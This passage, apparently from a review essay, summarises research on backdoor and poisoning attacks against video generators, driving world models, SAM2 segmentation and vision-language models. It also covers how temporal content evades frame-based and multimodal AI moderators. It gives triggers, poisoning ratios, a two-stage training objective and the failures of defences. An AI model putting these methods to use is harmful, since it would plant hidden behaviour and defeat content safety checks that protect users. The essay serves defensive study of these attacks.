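| LaVie | Changing style | 90.2% | 76.4% | 320 |
| Open-Sora | None (clean fine-tuning) | 0% | 89.6% | 311 |
| Open-Sora | Message in parts | 79.5% | 72.6% | 355 |
| Open-Sora | Changing object | 83.3% | 71.0% | 358 |
| Open-Sora | Changing style | 93.5% | 74.9% | 312 |

The team describes the original content as well preserved because the figure stays above 70%. That is fair for LaVie, where the attack lowered the figure by 2 to 6 percentage points. On Open-Sora it fell by 15 to 19 points, so roughly one triggered video in six lost some content it would otherwise have shown.

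A customer would probably compare the finished model with the one they sent out. The original LaVie had an FVD of 394, so all three backdoored versions look like improvements. The original Open-Sora had an FVD of 342, and two of its backdoored versions are slightly worse. A customer who received one of those two might complain about the quality of the work but wouldn't be able to tell from the score that the model had a backdoor.

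Further training on clean videos didn't remove the backdoor. The attack's success rate stayed above 80% for all three kinds of content through as many as 100 passes over clean data equal to 10% of the original training set. A multimodal model judged whether each attack succeeded. This was ordinary fine-tuning, which also fails against many image backdoors, and the team didn't try a stronger method such as FT-SAM. Scrambling parts of the prompt didn't help either, because light changes left the backdoor working and heavy ones destroyed the user's request along with it.

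The attack is also cheap. Producing the 200 poisoned videos took about two hours on one graphics processor, which the team prices at $6.33, and the customer pays for the fine-tuning.

### What a frame-by-frame check misses

Many safety checks for generated video come from image generation. A program samples frames, scores each for harmful content, and blocks the video if any score is too high. According to *BadVideo*, OpenAI's video generator Sora checked one frame per second.

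Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, prove a simple limit on such checks. If $s(f_t)$ is the score of frame $t$, a program that checks every frame blocks the video when

$$\max_t s(f_t) > \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. Shuffling the frames doesn't change the highest score. With frame scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the maximum is 0.3 in any order. Suppose a video is harmful only because of the order of its frames, so that a shuffled copy is harmless. A program that accepts the harmless copy must then accept the harmful original too, whatever the threshold. The same applies to a program that averages the features of all frames before making one decision.

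The experiments used ordinary generators without backdoors, so this weakness doesn't depend on an attacker tampering with the model. The checking program sampled 8 of the 97 frames in each clip. About a third of the harmful clips that passed contained an unsafe frame that the sample missed, and checking every frame would have caught them. The rest passed even when the program checked all 97. In a study, 110 participants would have blocked 70.6% of the harmful clips that passed, but only 16.0% of the shuffled copies and 5.0% of harmless control clips.

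The proof covers only part of the BadVideo attack. Frame order matters when a landscape turns into a wasteland, because the reversed video shows the land being restored. But when a message is split across frames, a program could find it by examining several frames together, even without knowing their order. Both cases call for a model that processes many frames at once.

*BadVideo* tested this with GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal model from 2024. GPT-4o detected 12% of the backdoored videos when told only to look for harmful content, and 52% when also told that such content might unfold over time or be split between frames. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, went from 0% to 12%. Two models built for moderation, OpenAI's Omni-Moderation and Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, detected none in either case, because their lists of hazards don't include content that changes over time.

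The number of frames made a large difference to GPT-4o, even with the warning.

| Frames | Detected | Tokens processed | Time per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 360 | 2.8 seconds |
| 2 | 12% | 615 | 4.2 seconds |
| 4 | 20% | 1,140 | 5.0 seconds |
| 8 | 25% | 2,170 | 7.1 seconds |
| 16 | 52% | 4,214 | 12.6 seconds |

The team objects to the time needed to process more frames, but processing 16 times as many took only 4.5 times as long. The detection rate also more than doubled between 8 and 16 frames, so sampling more frames might have improved it further on longer videos. But the paper gives no false-alarm rate for these tests, and warning a model may also lead it to flag more clean videos.

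Detection seems difficult largely because defenders don't know what to look for. To measure the attack's success automatically, the team gave a multimodal model all the frames and had it check for the attacker's particular content. The model found that content in 80.5% to 96.4% of the videos. A defender who had seen one example could presumably search for others in the same way.

Checking generated videos for anything the prompt didn't mention is a poor way to detect backdoors, because clean videos also contain many details that nobody requested. In a test with 50 backdoored and 50 clean videos, this method flagged 18% of the backdoored ones and 22% of the clean ones.

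### Tests with newer models

*Distributed Implicit Harm* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as BadVideo, later tested moderation on a larger scale, though not on the output of backdoored models. The study produced 6,742 videos made up of separate visual segments. In the harmful videos, every segment is harmless by itself but the sequence conveys something harmful, such as an insulting comparison. The other videos cover similar subjects and are harmless as a whole. The table shows the share of harmful videos that each model detected, with and without guidance about categories of harm.

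| Model | Without guidance | With guidance | Harmless videos judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.9% | 44.3% | 97.1% and 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2% | 14.5% | 100% and 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 38.3% | 99.8% and 99.1% |

These figures show that the problem persisted beyond the models of 2024, though they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 52% because the harmful content differs and may be subtler here. The low false-alarm rates suggest that the models had a high threshold for flagging content, so a service that could tolerate more false alarms might catch more of the harmful material.

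People judged 96.25% of the harmful videos to be harmful when they watched them in full, but 2.5% when they saw only the separate segments in shuffled order.

Training can correct much of the weakness. After Wang and colleagues trained models on videos with written explanations of how the harm arises, the strongest model's detection improved by more than 60 percentage points, without more errors on harmless videos. The training and test videos came from the same production process, so the gain may be smaller on other material. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that takes the order of frames into account. Given a harmful clip and a shuffled copy, it would rank the original as more suspicious about 74% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for a frame-by-frame check. This is still not reliable enough for a service that moderates millions of videos.

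### User actions as the trigger

Some newer video generators let a user steer a camera through a scene as the model generates it. The model computes each new stretch of video from the earlier ones and the user's movements so far. *BadAction* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) uses those movements as the trigger. When the user goes straight, turns left, goes straight and turns right, using the exact movements the attacker chose, the picture freezes and stops responding to any command.

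The attacker fine-tunes a model, weighting poisoned examples three times as heavily as clean ones in the loss, and uploads it for others to download. In the experiments, the training set had only 100 clips, 37.5% of them poisoned. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the video froze, meaning that its successive frames were more alike than those in any of 100 normal videos. By this measure, the attack on Astra, a research model, succeeded 91.0% of the time. Ten volunteers put the rate at 89.6%.

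Triggers in the starting image or the text succeeded less often under the same training. SIG's stripes worked 69.4% of the time, WaNet's warp 48.6% and a fixed word in the prompt 29.7%. An attack that required triggers in the movements, the image and the text together worked 80.4% of the time. This combination is much less likely to occur by accident, which could matter because an ordinary user might well take a route similar to the movement trigger. The experiments don't show how closely a route has to match that trigger to activate the backdoor.

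Wu and colleagues tested two detectors designed for image generators, T2IShield and UFID, on 100 triggered and 100 clean inputs. At a stated false-alarm rate of 5%, T2IShield caught 50% of the triggered inputs and UFID caught 18%. T2IShield caught at least 90% of inputs with image triggers. The difference is probably because both detectors examine text and images but not the user's movements.

T2IShield might have caught more triggered inputs with a looser threshold. The paper reports that 98.0% of the inputs T2IShield flagged were triggered, which works out to one false alarm among the 100 clean inputs, rather than five.

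The backdoor also made the model's normal videos worse, raising FVD without the trigger from 345.7 to 759.1. Wu and colleagues say the attack preserves quality, and it does about as well as the other backdoors they tested, but a buyer with a clean model for comparison could notice the difference. The frozen picture is easy to detect too. A service could log the commands that came just before each freeze and look for a recurring pattern.

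### Predicted road scenes

A video that looks normal but is wrong is more dangerous. Some experimental self-driving systems include a world model, which predicts the next few frames from the car's camera, and a planner, which uses the world model's internal features to choose a path. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned the world model's training data so that an oncoming delivery rider dressed in yellow disappears from the predicted video.

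The poisoned clips show the rider in the first four frames but not in the next four, which are unaltered footage of the road. About 1,400 of the 28,130 clips, or 5%, were poisoned. In tests where the rider was visible in all four observed frames, the rider was missing from the prediction 92.5% of the time, and the planner continued when it should have slowed down or stopped 90.3% of the time. Both happened in 86.2% of these tests, although the attacker had not altered the planner's training data.

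Because the predicted road looks realistic, checking the output's quality won't expose the backdoor. In the poisoned training clips, however, a rider approaching the car in one frame is gone in the next, and a program that tracks objects could look for such disappearances. It would also flag some clean clips, since real riders sometimes turn off or pass behind a vehicle.

### Making objects vanish from a segmentation

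Video segmentation models find the outline of an object in every frame. With SAM2, a widely used model from Meta, the user marks the object with a point, a box or an outline, called a mask, and the model follows it through the video. Medical tools and self-driving research build on models of this kind.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, tried to make SAM2 return an empty mask whenever a trigger was present, as if the object weren't there. Ordinary image attacks hardly worked. With 5% of the training data poisoned, these attacks emptied at most 4.0% of the masks when the user marked a point, and none when the user drew a box or a mask. A clean model returned an empty mask in 2.1% of frames when given a point.

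One reason is that the user's mark already gives the model the object's location, which counteracts the trigger. Zhang and colleagues also compared how clean frames and their triggered copies affect the training of the image encoder, the part of the model that computes features. Each training example has a gradient, the direction in which it pushes the encoder's weights. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two frames' gradients, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. For an ordinary patch attack the average was about 0.27, so the two frames pushed the encoder in partly similar directions and it never learned to represent the trigger separately. Maps of the model's attention also suggested this, as they showed no focus on the patch.

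The team's attack, BadVSFM, trains the encoder and the rest of the model separately. In the first stage, it minimises

$$\lambda\,\|f(\tilde{x}) - c\|^2 + \|f(x) - f_0(x)\|^2$$

averaged over the training frames. Here $f$ is the encoder, $\tilde{x}$ is a frame with the trigger, $x$ is a clean frame, $f_0$ is a clean encoder and $c$ is a fixed set of features. The first term moves all triggered frames to the same place in feature space, and the second keeps clean frames where they were. In the second stage, the attacker trains the decoder, which draws the mask, to return an empty one for those features whatever the user has marked. The attack on object trackers from 2022 also pushed triggered and clean features apart.

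With this training, the average cosine fell to −0.21. Leaving out one stage gives better evidence for the explanation. Without the first stage, the patch attack succeeded 3.9% of the time with a point and never with a box. Without the second stage, it succeeded more than 94% of the time with either, but the model became much worse at clean videos.

The table compares ordinary training with the two-stage method on DAVIS, a standard collection of 150 videos. FIBA is an attack from medical imaging that alters an image's low frequencies.

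| Trigger | Point: ordinary, two-stage | Box: ordinary, two-stage | Mask: ordinary, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3.5%, 93.0% | 0%, 92.2% | 0%, 48.3% |
| Blending | 3.4%, 95.3% | 0%, 94.1% | 0%, 66.1% |
| WaNet | 3.5%, 85.5% | 0%, 87.0% | 0%, 43.6% |
| FIBA | 4.0%, 64.9% | 0%, 52.2% | 0%, 26.3% |

An object is harder to make vanish when the user marks it more precisely, and a full mask in the first frame cuts the success rate by at least a quarter in every row. Everyday objects also worked as triggers. With a leaf, a traffic cone or a baseball edited into the scene, the attack succeeded more than 91% of the time when the user marked the object with a point. The attack was weaker when the trigger was very small or mostly covered. In the main tests, every frame of the video contained the trigger, so the results don't show how many frames an attacker needs.

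Zhang and colleagues say that the attack largely preserves performance on clean videos. That is true compared with ordinary attacks, but less so compared with a clean model. With a point prompt and the patch trigger, the overlap between the predicted and true masks, divided by the total area they cover, fell from 0.642 to 0.556. The average of this measure and a score for how accurately the model draws the object's edge fell from 0.526 to 0.377, which implies that the edge score dropped by about half, from 0.41 to 0.20. Users who need precise outlines, such as radiologists, might notice this drop.

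### Defences for segmentation models

None of the five defences the team tried did much against the patch version of the attack. Fine-tuning on clean data raised its success rate with a point prompt from 93.0% to more than 97%. Pruning left it between 91.5% and 98.2%, but the team deleted at most 30 channels and the model's accuracy hardly changed, so a defender could have pruned more. After spectral signatures and STRIP, the attack still succeeded 97.9% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many triggered frames these two methods flagged, so it is hard to tell why they failed. PGBD, a 2025 method that corrects a model's features, lowered the rate to 91.5%.

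A simpler check might work better against this attack. On both datasets in the study, a clean model never returned an empty mask when the user had drawn a box or a mask. An application could therefore raise an alarm when an object vanishes immediately after the user marks it. Objects do leave the frame in real videos, so the alarm would need to account for their movement. An attacker could make the model return a wrong mask instead of an empty one, but that was harder to achieve. When the target mask was a circle in the middle of the frame, the model's output overlapped with it by an average of only 42.0% for point prompts and 14.7% for mask prompts.

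### Language models that take video as input

So far, no primary study seems to have examined backdoors in language models that take video as input. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists 65 peer-reviewed works, of which 11 concern attacks during training and only four specifically target video.

The closest studies describe attacks on video models that nobody has tampered with. Despite its title, *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that interferes with the choice of frames when the model is already in use. *VidDoS* (2026) describes a patch meant to disrupt the service by making a model's answers needlessly long. The same patch appears in every frame, because sampling and averaging over frames dilute fainter noise. A faint backdoor trigger in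 a video might be diluted in the same way.

For still images, *BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares 12 backdoor attacks on two open models that answer questions about pictures. With about 1% of the training examples poisoned, a trigger in the question made the models refuse to answer at least 99.9% of the time. A small patch in the picture worked 0% of the time on one model and 5.2% on the other, while a faint picture blended over the whole image worked 97.3% and 64.3% of the time. When an attack used triggers in both the text and the image, the models usually learned to rely on the text. This is a reason to vary the questions as well as the videos when testing a video-language model for backdoors.
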